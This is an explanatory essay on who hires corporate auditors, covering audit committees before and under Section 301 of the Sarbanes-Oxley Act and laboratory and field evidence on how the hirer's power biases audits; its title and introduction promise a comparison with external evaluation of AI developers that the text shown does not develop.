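# Who hires the auditor: audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and external evaluation of AI developers

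## How company audits work and who hired the auditor before 2002

In an audit, an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish audited statements every year. Until 2002, federal law mostly left open who inside a company should pick the auditor. That summer, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gives the job to the audit committee, a group of board members who are independent of the company's executives. AI developers now face a related question, because outsiders have begun to evaluate their models and safety practices, and somebody has to choose those evaluators and read their findings.

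### Who does what in an audit

The executives who run a company (its management) prepare the financial statements: a balance sheet of what the company owns and owes, an income statement, and a statement of cash flows. Investors use these to decide whether to buy or sell the company's shares, and banks use them to decide whether to lend. Investors and banks can't go through the company's books themselves, so the auditor does some of that checking for them. This helps only if they believe the auditor would report a problem.

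Formally, authority starts with the shareholders, who elect the board of directors. The board oversees management, and its audit committee oversees financial reporting and the audit. In practice, for much of the last century, the management of large companies in effect selected the directors who were meant to oversee it. Loomis (1978), a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, explained why in *Audit Committees*, a speech to British accountants. When a company had a great many small shareholders, few of them had the means or the interest to control it, so they signed and returned the voting forms that management sent them. Boards became panels of advisers. Loomis did not think this a bad system, since it allowed quick decisions, but he noted that much depended on "the competence and character of management".

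Audits also create a conflict of interest, because the company pays the auditor who examines it. The SEC warned in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that an auditor who sees management as an employer, with the power to hire, fire and set pay, may lack the incentive to raise concerns. Investors who suspect this will trust the audit less, even if the auditor did honest work.

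Institutional Investor's *The Enron Effect*, a magazine survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, suggests that boards and their audit committees usually selected the auditor before 2002, although people often describe executives as having made the choice. In the survey, 56.2 percent of CFOs said the audit committee selected the auditor, 37.1 percent said the full board did, and fewer than 7 percent named an executive. Management set the audit fee at about half of the companies, with the CFO setting it at 48.3 percent and the chief executive at 2.2 percent.

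These figures deserve some caution. The magazine drew on a pool of 1,600 CFOs and did not report how many replied, but the percentages on the main questions are all consistent with a sample of only 89. A CFO could also truthfully answer "the audit committee" when the committee had only voted for the firm the CFO proposed. The survey is therefore much better evidence of formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, than of actual influence, the ability to determine the decision in practice. Executives may well have had considerable influence at companies where the board held the legal right.

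### Attempts to put directors in between

According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 123* (1972), some people were calling as far back as 1917 for American shareholders, rather than directors or executives, to appoint the auditor, as shareholders in Britain and Canada did. The United States eventually gave the job to a committee of directors instead, in good part because of a fraud.

McKesson and Robbins, a drug company, reported total assets of $87 million in its 1937 accounts. About $20 million of that, in inventory and unpaid customer bills, did not exist, and neither did $18 million of its sales. Top management had kept the scheme going for about ten years. The accounts had been audited, but auditors at the time did not generally watch companies count their inventory. In its 1940 report on the case, the SEC recommended that companies set up an audit committee of directors who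 were not officers of the company. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) made a similar suggestion at about the same time. Loomis explained that an auditor can act more independently if directors from outside management choose the auditor, approve the audit plan and are available to the auditor when there is a serious disagreement.

For one kind of business this became law. The Investment Company Act of 1940, which covers mutual funds and the like, requires a majority of a fund's disinterested directors to select its auditor, as the SEC pointed out when it wrote the rules for everyone else six decades later. Ordinary companies only had the SEC's advice, and most of them did not take it. General Motors had had an audit committee since 1939, but Loomis reported that among nearly 900 companies in contact with the Conference Board, a business organization, only 24 percent had one in 1967. The share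 then rose to 45 percent in 1972 and 90 percent in 1977. (These were probably the bigger companies. About 11,000 had registered with the SEC by then, and the figures reveal little about the rest.)

In 1972 the SEC endorsed audit committees of outside directors for all companies with publicly held shares. A year later the NYSE told its listed companies that such a committee was no longer a "corporate luxury", and in 1974 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose whether they had one. A wave of scandals over bribes to foreign officials followed. Managers had not reported the payments to their boards or auditors. Some auditors came across suspicious transactions anyway, and Loomis argued that such problems were more likely to come out if the auditor could take them to an audit committee. When the SEC settled cases over these payments, it made companies create audit committees.

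In 1977 the NYSE turned its recommendation into a rule. Every American company with common stock on the exchange had to have an audit committee by 30 June 1978, made up solely of directors "independent of management". But the exchange largely let each board decide who counted as independent. Former officers of the company could serve if the board approved, and a director who was also the company's lawyer was disqualified only if the board found the relationship material. Loomis admitted that the SEC had the same trouble with its own disclosure rules, because everyone agreed that committee members should be independent but disagreed about what that meant.

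In 1978 the accountants' professional body considered a more drastic rule, under which auditors would refuse or qualify their opinion if a client had no audit committee. The idea was poorly received at a public hearing in Chicago, and Loomis expected it to fail. The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission after its chairman, also supported strong, independent audit committees in its report. Five accounting and finance associations had sponsored the commission to find out what leads to fraudulent accounts and how to reduce them.

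### The 1999 listing standards

By the late 1990s most large companies had an audit committee, but it was less clear whether the committees did much. The magazine CFO reported that Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, complained in 1998 of committees that met only a few times a year, gave the accounts a cursory look, and included members who were unqualified or too close to management. In September of that year the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq market, responded by setting up the Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees. Its eleven members included both auditors and executives of audited companies, among them the heads of two of the largest audit firms, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, and the chief executive of Pfizer.

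The SEC's press release *NYSE Chair Richard Grasso, NASD Chair Frank Zarb, and Blue Ribbon Panel* (1999) sets out the ten recommendations the panel made in February 1999. For companies worth more than $200 million, the panel recommended audit committees of at least three directors, all independent and able to read financial statements, and at least one with accounting or financial expertise. It also recommended that auditors discuss with the committee the quality of a company's accounting, not just whether it was acceptable. The sixth recommendation was that every listed company's audit committee have a charter specifying that the auditor answers to the board and the audit committee "as representatives of shareholders", and that those two bodies have the ultimate authority to select, evaluate and replace the auditor.

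On 14 December 1999 the SEC approved new listing standards for the NYSE and Nasdaq. Companies must meet these standards for their shares to trade on an exchange, so unlike a panel's advice, they are binding. The NYSE standard required audit committees to have at least three members, none with a relationship to the company that might interfere with their independence (SEC, *NYSE Rulemaking*, 1999). Nasdaq had previously accepted two members with an independent majority, but its new standard also required three, all independent (SEC, *NASD Rulemaking*, 1999).

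Both standards were weaker than the panel's proposal in places. The panel had wanted to keep former employees off the committee for five years, and the exchanges settled on three. It had also wanted to exclude any director who took pay from the company for anything but board service, but Nasdaq allowed up to $60,000 a year. The NYSE left most business ties to the board's judgment, so a paid consultant could sit on the company's audit committee if the board decided the relationship did no harm. In exceptional circumstances, each market let a board appoint one member who failed part of the independence test if the company disclosed the reasons. Small companies on Nasdaq could keep the old two-member rule.

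The exchanges followed the panel closely on the choice of auditor and gave "ultimate authority" to the board and the audit committee together. Exxon objected that only one body can have ultimate authority. The objection was reasonable, and it mattered which body had that authority because the full board normally includes the chief executive. The NYSE kept the wording, but it softened another provision in response to the audit firms Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which protested that no committee could "ensure" an auditor's independence. In the final text, the committee recommends that the board take appropriate action "to satisfy itself" of the auditor's independence.

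NYSE companies with too few audit committee members had eighteen months, until June 2001, to find more. Many companies therefore had a fully or nearly fully independent audit committee before Congress required one. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) recounts that when a senator asked in 2002 whether audit committees should consist entirely of independent directors, two experts told him that this was already the practice. Both had served on the Blue Ribbon Committee and had some reason to think well of its results, but the listing standards, exceptions aside, support what they said.

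### Enron, WorldCom and the Act

Enron also had an audit committee, but the company went bankrupt in December 2001 after revelations of fraudulent accounting and of deals that enriched its executives. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the best-known firms in the profession, collapsed as well. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 percent in June 2001 to 20 percent a year later.

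The House of Representatives passed a reform bill in April 2002. The Senate's tougher bill moved slowly until a second scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom, broke that summer. The Senate then approved its bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and negotiators from the two chambers reached agreement on 24 July, according to the Congressional Record (2002). WorldCom filed for bankruptcy between those two dates. The final text was close to the Senate's, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

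Romano, a Yale law professor and severe critic of the Act, regards its rules on company boards as old proposals that former officials attached to a crisis. This seems right about the history of audit committees, at least, since the SEC had been recommending them for 62 years. The idea may still have been a good one, but nobody designed it with Enron in mind. Walter Schuetze, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the Senate at the time that Enron's problems lay in the accounting rules and not in a lack of independence or oversight, but the senators did not pursue his point.

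### How researchers judge audits

To find out whether a different way of hiring auditors leads to better audits, researchers need a way to measure audit quality. They cannot watch auditors at work, so they look at what companies and auditors publish, where four results come up repeatedly.

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. For example, a company might report a profit of $50 million for 2000, then announce two years later that the true figure was $30 million because some of the sales never took place. If the auditor gave the original accounts a clean opinion, it probably missed the problem or let it pass.

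Abnormal accruals take more explaining. An accrual is an accounting entry that records income or a cost at a different time from the cash payment, as when a company ships goods in December, counts the sale that year and gets the money in February. Many accruals rest on estimates, and this gives management room to move profit from one year to another. Researchers therefore build a statistical model of the accruals they would expect from a company and subtract that figure from the accruals it reported:

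abnormal accruals = reported accruals − expected accruals

If the model predicts $10 million and the company reports $16 million, its abnormal accruals are $6 million. Researchers treat large abnormal accruals as a sign of earnings management, in which executives steer the reported profit. Romano notes that earnings management is often within the accounting rules, although the SEC considers it inappropriate.

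A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that there is substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business. An auditor might give one to a retailer that has a large loan due in six months and no way to repay it. Management rarely welcomes the warning, so an auditor's willingness to give it is some evidence that the auditor is independent.

The last result is meeting analysts' forecasts exactly or beating them by a cent. For example, stock analysts predict that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and it reports $1.01. One such case means nothing, but when a company does this repeatedly, researchers suspect that management is adjusting the numbers and that the auditor is allowing it. All four measures are imperfect. A restatement, for instance, only reveals an error that somebody caught, and an honest company can have unusual accruals in a year when its business changes.

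## Why the power to hire an auditor might bias the audit

The argument for taking the choice of auditor away from management has three premises: auditors want to keep their clients, whoever can dismiss an auditor can punish an unwelcome finding, and management sometimes wants findings softened. If these are true, auditors should become more candid once the power to dismiss them passes to somebody who doesn't share management's wishes. The same reasoning applies to any examiner who hopes for repeat business, and some of the best evidence for it comes from outside accounting.

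### Clients, dismissal and what management wants

Audit firms depend on fees that recur every year, so they clearly want to keep clients. It is harder to show that they lose business by reporting problems. Some evidence comes from audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud before they reach its accounts. An auditor who finds a serious flaw in these controls, called a material weakness, must issue an adverse opinion, which embarrasses management. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that issue more adverse opinions grow more slowly. A 2019 version of the study, described in Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, covered 885 local offices of 358 US audit firms over 13 years. It found that when an office reported a material weakness at one or more clients, its fees grew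 about 8 percent less the next year than they otherwise would have, in addition to the fees it lost when criticized clients left.

Other companies seem to notice which offices are strict and avoid them. But an office might also grow slowly because companies in its area are doing badly, which could cause weak controls as well. It is less clear how often the criticized clients dismiss their auditor. Accounting Today reported that they often switched, but PubKGroup's *Companies appear to avoid hiring auditors with a history of critical audits*, which covered the same research, described these dismissals as less apparent than the avoidance by other companies.

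Individual accountants can suffer too. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) studied how audit firms reassign partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, after an adverse opinion on a client's internal controls. According to Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*, the consequences for partners were greatest when the opinion depended more on judgment and when the client was more important to the firm. So losing a client may seriously hurt the partner in charge even if a large firm can easily afford the loss.

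The power to dismiss also lets managers put pressure on an auditor at once, whereas the penalties for approving false accounts are uncertain and often come years later, as *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases* notes. Accounting standards are often vague, so an auditor who wants to agree with management can usually find a justification. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that even auditors of high integrity cannot be impartial about the companies that hire them, because people's interests shape how they read the evidence, often before they have made any conscious decision.

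The SEC pointed to market pressure on managers for good short-term results, which gets worse when executives' pay depends on the share price. But not every manager wants a soft audit, because a sound company can raise money more cheaply when investors trust its auditor. In *The Impact of Risk and the Potential for Loss*, an experiment by Hurley, Mayhew and colleagues, managers who faced more risk or stood to lose money were less likely to hire the best auditor available. This led to more misreporting, and investors overpaid by more. The pattern is unfortunate because investors most need a strict audit when a company is in trouble.

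Coffee (2019) suggests in *Why do auditors fail?* that managements may prefer a "deferential and perfunctory audit". If they do, auditors gain little by doing better work than their competitors, so it makes sense for them to compete by cutting costs.

There is some evidence that an auditor who wants to please a client will move toward whatever the client prefers, even if that is a stricter audit. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, 2018) reports on an experimental market in which some auditors also sold consulting. The planned comparisons showed no difference in audit quality. Unplanned analyses showed that consulting made auditors cooperate more with managers, which improved audits when managers wanted good ones and worsened them when managers did not. An unplanned result is only tentative evidence, but this one fits the argument that the trouble comes from the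 wishes of the person who hires the auditor.

### When silence pays

The argument can take the form of an inequality. Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has overstated its profit, and management wants the auditor to let it pass. The auditor gains by silence when:

added chance of dismissal × value of the client > chance of being caught × loss if caught

The left side is the auditor's expected loss from speaking up, and the right side is its expected loss from keeping quiet. Only the added chance of dismissal counts, because companies also change auditors for reasons unrelated to any finding.

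In an example with invented numbers, the client is worth $5 million to the auditor in future profit. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the overstatement comes out and costs the auditor $10 million in damages and lost business, so silence has an expected cost of $1 million. Whether silence is more profitable than speaking up then depends on how likely the auditor is to lose the client by speaking up.

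| Who decides on dismissal (invented cases) | Added chance of dismissal | Expected cost of speaking up | Expected cost of silence | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 40% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Silence |
| A committee that makes up its own mind | 10% | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | Speaking up |
| A committee that mostly follows management | 30% | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | Silence |

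With these numbers, the auditor's decision changes when the added risk of dismissal falls below 20 percent. A reform that lowers that risk from 40 to 30 percent reduces the pressure on the auditor but doesn't change the decision, even though the law now puts a committee in charge. Formal authority therefore helps only to the extent that it gives the committee actual influence. How often committees really decide is a separate empirical question. A committee could also lower the added risk below 10 percent. If it dismissed auditors for keeping quiet, speaking up would make an auditor's position safer, and the left side would be negative.

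The inequality simplifies the auditor's decision, because few auditors find a clear overstatement and then calculate whether to report it. More often they must decide how hard to question a doubtful estimate, or how hard to look for problems in the first place. An auditor who never looks has nothing to report and may be much harder to blame. The value of a client can also differ between the firm and the partner, since $5 million may be a small sum to a national firm but most of a partner's business.

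### What else restrains an auditor

Critics of the argument can accept the inequality and reply that the expected cost of silence is usually large because it includes damage to the auditor's reputation. An auditor sells credibility, so a firm that investors don't believe has nothing to offer a client. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, puts reputation first among three incentives for good audits. Gunther and Moore, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concluded that market forces have tended over time to fit the auditor's role to investors' needs. In the invented example, a loss of $25 million instead of $10 million would raise the expected cost of silence to $2.5 million, and the auditor would be better off being candid even with management in full control.

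Arthur Andersen's collapse shows how large the loss can be, but the prospect of such a loss did not keep the firm out of trouble. Investors may value a reputation for strictness, but if Cowle and Rowe are right, the companies that choose auditors seem to avoid strict ones. As long as management chooses the auditor, concern for reputation gives auditors reasons to be both strict and lenient.

Lawsuits and official penalties also discourage an auditor from staying silent, and they can work without changing who hires the auditor. Church and Kuang (2009) tested something similar in an experiment with investors and financial advisers who had conflicts of interest. When investors knew about the conflict and could pay to punish the adviser, the advisers' bias fell markedly and investors were better off. But someone has to discover the bad advice first, and even a huge penalty adds very little if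 the chance of being caught is close to zero.

Another reason for doubt is that suspicious accounting is less widespread than the incentives might suggest. Before the Act restricted such work, many auditors also earned large consulting fees from the companies they audited, which made those clients more valuable to keep. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners?* describes work by Larcker and Richardson, who found a positive association between these fees and unusual accounting in only 8.5 percent of the cases they studied. Most auditors, then, probably did not compromise their judgment for consulting income. The 8.5 percent were mostly companies with signs of weak governance, such as large insider holdings and few institutional investors. This pattern complicates the arguments on both sides, because it suggests that ordinary restraints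 often suffice but fail where oversight of management is weak.

Professional norms are harder to measure. An accountant may refuse to approve false accounts because approving them would be wrong, whatever the odds of getting caught. Bazerman and his colleagues would reply that norms can stop only an accountant who notices the problem. Someone who has sincerely come to see an aggressive estimate as reasonable feels no conflict with the norm.

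### Experiments with a different hirer

Laboratory markets let researchers change who hires the auditor while keeping much else the same. In the usual design, some participants play managers, who produce assets and sell them to other participants, who play investors. A manager reports what an asset is worth, and an auditor verifies the report. Because the researchers know the true value, they can count false reports directly. With real companies, they have to rely on signs like restatements.

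*Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) used this kind of market to compare rules on who hires and fires the auditor. When investors held that power instead of managers, the share of independence violations fell significantly. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations also increased the total gains from trade, so the improvement did not merely shift money from managers to investors.

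This is the most direct test of the argument, and the result supports it. But Mayhew and Pike gave the power to hire the auditor to the people who lose money when a report is false, so their result shows the effect of a stronger change than removing management from the decision.

*Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire, 2019) tested hiring by an independent third party with no stake in the audit. The third party picked auditors at random, so no report could win or lose an auditor future work. The researchers also told auditors explicitly that the third party was hiring them on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly compared with a market in which managers hired the auditors. In the inequality, random hiring reduces the added chance of dismissal to zero, so even a small risk of being caught should be enough to make honest reporting more profitable.

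In another version of the experiment, the third party considered auditors' past accuracy when hiring, and quality rose further. Auditors could now lose work by being wrong, so the third party's power to hire gave them a reason to be careful. An audit committee could in principle use its hiring power the same way, but it would need to know which auditors had been accurate. The third party in the laboratory had that information, whereas a committee may learn about a missed error years later or never.

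Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire replaced a financial tie to managers with a stated duty to investors, so the main improvement has two possible causes. Some auditors may have behaved better because managers could no longer reward them, and others because they were reminded that they worked for investors. The Act also made both kinds of change when it moved the power to hire auditors from executives to a committee that represents shareholders.

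### Choosing and paying

A client can influence an auditor by choosing it or by paying it. The client usually does both, but a reform may change only one, so it helps to study them separately. Pensamiento and Valdés did this in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a recent experiment on social audits, in which outside auditors check how responsibly a company's suppliers behave.

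Participants played six rounds in groups of two firms and two auditors, and the groups changed each round. Each firm was secretly either good or bad. The auditor saw imperfect evidence, a set of plates, some of them damaged, and then reported the firm as good or bad. A firm earned more from a good report, whether or not it was true, while a nonprofit organization earned more from an accurate report. The auditor received a fixed fee of 60 tokens in every version, but one of the two firms was cheaper to audit, so auditors wanted to work for that firm.

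The versions differed in whether firms chose the auditor and whether they paid the fee. In one, the cheaper firm chose between the auditors after looking at their past reports, and firms paid the fee. In another, the computer matched firms and auditors at random, and firms still paid. In the last, matching was again random, but the fee did not come from the firms.

In a survey afterwards, 85 percent of the firms that could choose their auditor agreed that they preferred auditors with a record of favorable reports, and they acted on that preference. Auditors who had given favorable reports more than 80 percent of the time got the cheaper firm in 65 percent of cases, compared with 34 to 42 percent for stricter auditors.

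Pensamiento and Valdés also used a version of the inequality to work out what an auditor who cared only about money would do. Auditing the cheaper firm saved 50 tokens. If all other auditors always gave favorable reports, an auditor who did the same had an even chance of getting that firm in the next round, and one who gave an unfavorable report had no chance. A favorable report was therefore worth 25 tokens on average. A wrong report carried a 5 percent chance of a 25-token penalty, an average loss of 1.25 tokens at most. So an auditor who cared only about money would call every firm good, even if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. With random matching, favorable reports brought no future business, so the same auditor would report whichever type was more likely.

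When firms both chose and paid the auditor, 74 percent of reports were favorable, compared with 60 percent when firms only paid and 64 percent when they did neither. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The evidence was equally favorable under all three arrangements. The extra leniency came from cases where the evidence suggested a bad firm, which an audit is meant to detect.

A second study halved the saving to 25 tokens, and the pattern weakened. The shares of favorable reports were 69, 64 and 62 percent, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. But the difference was significant when the evidence gave the firm less than a one-in-three chance of being good. Across all cases with less than an even chance, auditors whom firms chose and paid reported 42 percent of firms as good, compared with 20 percent when firms only paid and 21 percent when they did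 neither.

The 42 percent is also good evidence that professional norms, or at least ordinary honesty, affect what auditors report. Selfish auditors would have reported all of those firms as good. Most of the time, people told the truth even though it was against their interest and lying carried almost no penalty. In the first study, auditors who said they felt obliged to be accurate were also less likely to pass a firm when the evidence was poor.

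Pensamiento and Valdés found that auditors' stated beliefs about the firms were no more favorable when firms chose their auditors. Instead, the auditors' reports differed from their beliefs, mostly among those who said they felt a strong obligation to the firm. The researchers conclude that auditors were returning a favor. This counts somewhat against the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe, although a game with plates and percentages leaves much less room for self-deception than a real set of accounts. The auditors also reported their sense of obligation after playing, so some may have been explaining their choices to themselves.

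If the result holds elsewhere, it is encouraging for reforms like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the company's money still pays the auditor. Pensamiento and Valdés suggest that taking away the power to choose might be enough. But they did not test a version in which firms chose the auditor and somebody else paid, so choosing may be harmful only when combined with paying. The firms that paid also had no control over the amount; they clicked a button to hand over 60 tokens. A finance chief who negotiates the fee every year, as many did before 2002, can reward or punish the auditor in a way that no firm in this experiment could.

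### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from audits of factory pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

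The rules gave auditors good reasons to be honest. The regulator could revoke their certification for a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them, so auditors were too unlikely to be caught for the penalty to matter much. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the researchers' estimate of what it cost to take and analyze the samples. Some auditors were evidently not measuring at all.

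The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
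- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one with a suspiciously wide margin. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Plants had reason to pollute less because the regulator imposed harsh penalties, including closure, when it had evidence of a serious violation.

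Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under the two systems, they found more truthful reporting when the plant had not hired the auditor. This suggests that the reform did not merely attract more honest auditors, and it makes it hard to blame false reports mainly on a few bad ones.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects experimentally, so it does not show that assigning auditors would have worked alone. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom the plant did not choose can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Checks do little if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient. Neither change helps if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Non-experimental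 evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own.

The Act resembles only part of this package. It took the choice of auditor from management, but the committee that now chooses belongs to the company, and nobody assigns auditors at random. Its closest equivalent to the repeat visits is a new oversight body that can investigate and fine audit firms. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. In a footnote on the Act, they mentioned the oversight body and the limits on other services but not the audit committee. Because the Act created the oversight body and moved the hiring power at the same time, better audits after 2002 could come from a higher chance of being caught, a lower chance of dismissal, or both.

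### From the laboratory to the boardroom

None of these experiments included a board of directors. In the laboratory markets, the "manager" is one person who wants to sell an asset. Kowaleski notes that this role stands for the client as a whole, both management and the board's committees. An audit committee exists to disagree with management when necessary, and these markets can't show what happens when it does.

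Directors also differ from the people who took over the hiring in these experiments. Mayhew and Pike's investors lost their own money when an audit failed, while a director may own few shares and owe the seat to the chief executive. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire's third party could not socialize with the manager. An audit committee gets much of its information about the auditor from executives who work with the auditor every day, so it may adopt their view without noticing. The experiments support giving the hiring power to someone management cannot sway, but they do not show whether a committee of directors meets that condition.

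Real auditors may also react differently. Pensamiento and Valdés's participants were about 20 years old on average and played for tokens. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), a working paper, reports an experiment with highly experienced auditors. They saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring, but those who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. This is an association between what the auditors perceived and what they said they were willing to do, and they had no client to lose, so it is weaker evidence than the behavior of auditors in Gujarat. Still, an experienced auditor may take a dominant chief executive as a warning sign and look harder.

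## What Section 301 moved from management to the audit committee

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a listed company's audit committee "directly responsible" for appointing the auditor, paying it and overseeing its work. It also gives the committee supporting powers, such as hiring its own lawyers. The SEC put the section into effect in 2003 through Rule 10A-3, which follows the statute closely but adds to it in a few places. The rule's current text is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under *Listing standards relating to audit committees*.

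The 1999 listing standards had given "ultimate authority" over the auditor to the board and the audit committee together. Section 301 names only the committee, so it took power from the full board as well as from management. In the CFO survey conducted after Enron's bankruptcy, executives set the audit fee far more often than they selected the auditor, so management probably lost more formal control over the auditor's pay than over the choice of auditor.

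A company may choose not to have a separate audit committee, but the SEC explained that the whole board then counts as the committee. Every director must then be independent, so the board could not include the chief executive.

### Choosing, keeping and paying the auditor

The power to appoint an auditor would have little lasting effect by itself. If a committee picked a strict firm but the CFO decided each year whether to renew its contract, the CFO could still drop the firm for speaking up.

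The statute does not mention renewal or dismissal. The SEC added "retention" to the committee's responsibilities and explained that the authority to retain an auditor includes the power to terminate it. This is arguably the committee's most important power, because in most years a company already has an auditor and only has to decide whether to keep it. But it would be weak alone, because a committee that could only protect the current auditor would have to accept management's choice of replacement once that auditor left.

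According to the SEC, the audit committee must have ultimate authority to approve all audit fees and terms, which would include the scope of the work. A CFO who kept this power could cut the fee until a careful audit was unprofitable, much as plants did in Gujarat. Giving the committee control over the fee alone would not be enough, since management could still dismiss a firm that used the money to do a thorough audit.

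Management might also try to win the auditor's goodwill by giving it other work. Another part of the Act largely prevents this. It bans auditors from selling their audit clients eight named kinds of service, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. The audit committee must approve any other service, such as tax advice, in advance. It can approve small jobs later if nobody recognized them as non-audit work at first and together they make up no more than 5 percent of what the company pays the auditor that year. If the company pays the auditor $2 million, the limit is $100,000, which is probably too little to win much goodwill.

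### Overseeing the audit and settling disputes

Oversight is the vaguest of the powers. Section 301 names only one task under it, settling disagreements between management and the auditor about financial reporting. A few commenters on the draft rule wanted limits on the committee's role or a clear list of the oversight tasks that would stay with management. The SEC refused and let each committee decide how closely to be involved.

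Suppose a company ships $6 million of goods in December to customers who may still return them. The CFO wants to count the sales this year, and the auditor wants to wait. Before the Act, the two could settle this between themselves, even if the CFO had considerable influence over whether the auditor kept the job. Now the audit committee is responsible for resolving the disagreement. If it agrees with the auditor, it can press management to change the accounts. If it agrees with the CFO, the auditor can still refuse to give a clean opinion.

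This power depends heavily on the others. An auditor who wins a dispute in January gains little if the CFO can replace the firm in June. The committee also can't settle a dispute it never hears about, and a CFO and an auditor who both want to avoid conflict may compromise before either calls it a disagreement.

For this reason it matters what the auditor has to tell the committee. Section 301 requires the auditor to report to the committee directly, and another subsection of the U.S. Code lists what the reports must contain:

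- the company's critical accounting policies and practices;
- any alternative treatments within the accounting rules that the auditor discussed with management, their consequences, and which one the auditor prefers;
- other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors that the auditor found and management left uncorrected.

The auditor's preference is especially useful to the committee because management may choose an aggressive accounting treatment that the rules allow, and the committee would otherwise see only the final figure. But these reports would be less reliable if management still hired the auditor. Without the reports, the committee could hire the auditor but would have to judge it mostly by what executives said.

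A 1995 law, codified in the same section of the U.S. Code, requires more of an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must inform management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody takes proper action, and the auditor expects to have to resign or depart from a standard opinion, the auditor must report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not get a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns. The law provides no such route to the SEC for an ordinary disagreement over an estimate, which usually goes no further than the committee.

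### Complaints, advisers and money

The audit committee relies on management for much of its information. The SEC reasoned that executives may not report their own questionable practices and that employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. The committee must therefore set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. A complaint may be the committee's only chance to learn of a problem that both the CFO and the auditor would rather ignore. Firms that sell complaint-handling services and some investors' representatives wanted the SEC to prescribe the procedures, but the SEC let each committee design its own, since a company with a few employees needs something different from a multinational.

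A director who receives an anonymous letter about false invoices can rarely investigate it alone, so Section 301 lets the audit committee hire independent lawyers and other advisers. Without this power, the committee would often have to ask people who work for management to investigate management. The committee doesn't have to hire outside advisers, and it may still consult the company's own lawyers.

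The company must pay for the auditor and the committee's advisers, and the committee decides how much is appropriate. Otherwise the CFO could keep the committee from hiring a lawyer by refusing to pay the bill. The SEC asked whether to cap the amount, and nearly everyone who answered opposed a cap, arguing that directors' legal duties to the company and oversight by the rest of the board would prevent abuse. The SEC set no limit. It also required companies to cover the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, which the statute does not mention. Funding alone would do little, because a committee without authority over the auditor could only pay for advice about decisions that others made.

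The SEC defended these powers mainly by reasoning about incentives. It said the benefits were hard to quantify, and it had no reliable basis for estimating how many companies would face higher costs.

### Enforcement through the stock exchanges

Section 301 required the SEC to direct the stock exchanges to refuse to list the securities of any company that fails to comply with its requirements. Each exchange then wrote its own rules. Nasdaq's version is Rule 5605, according to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements*.

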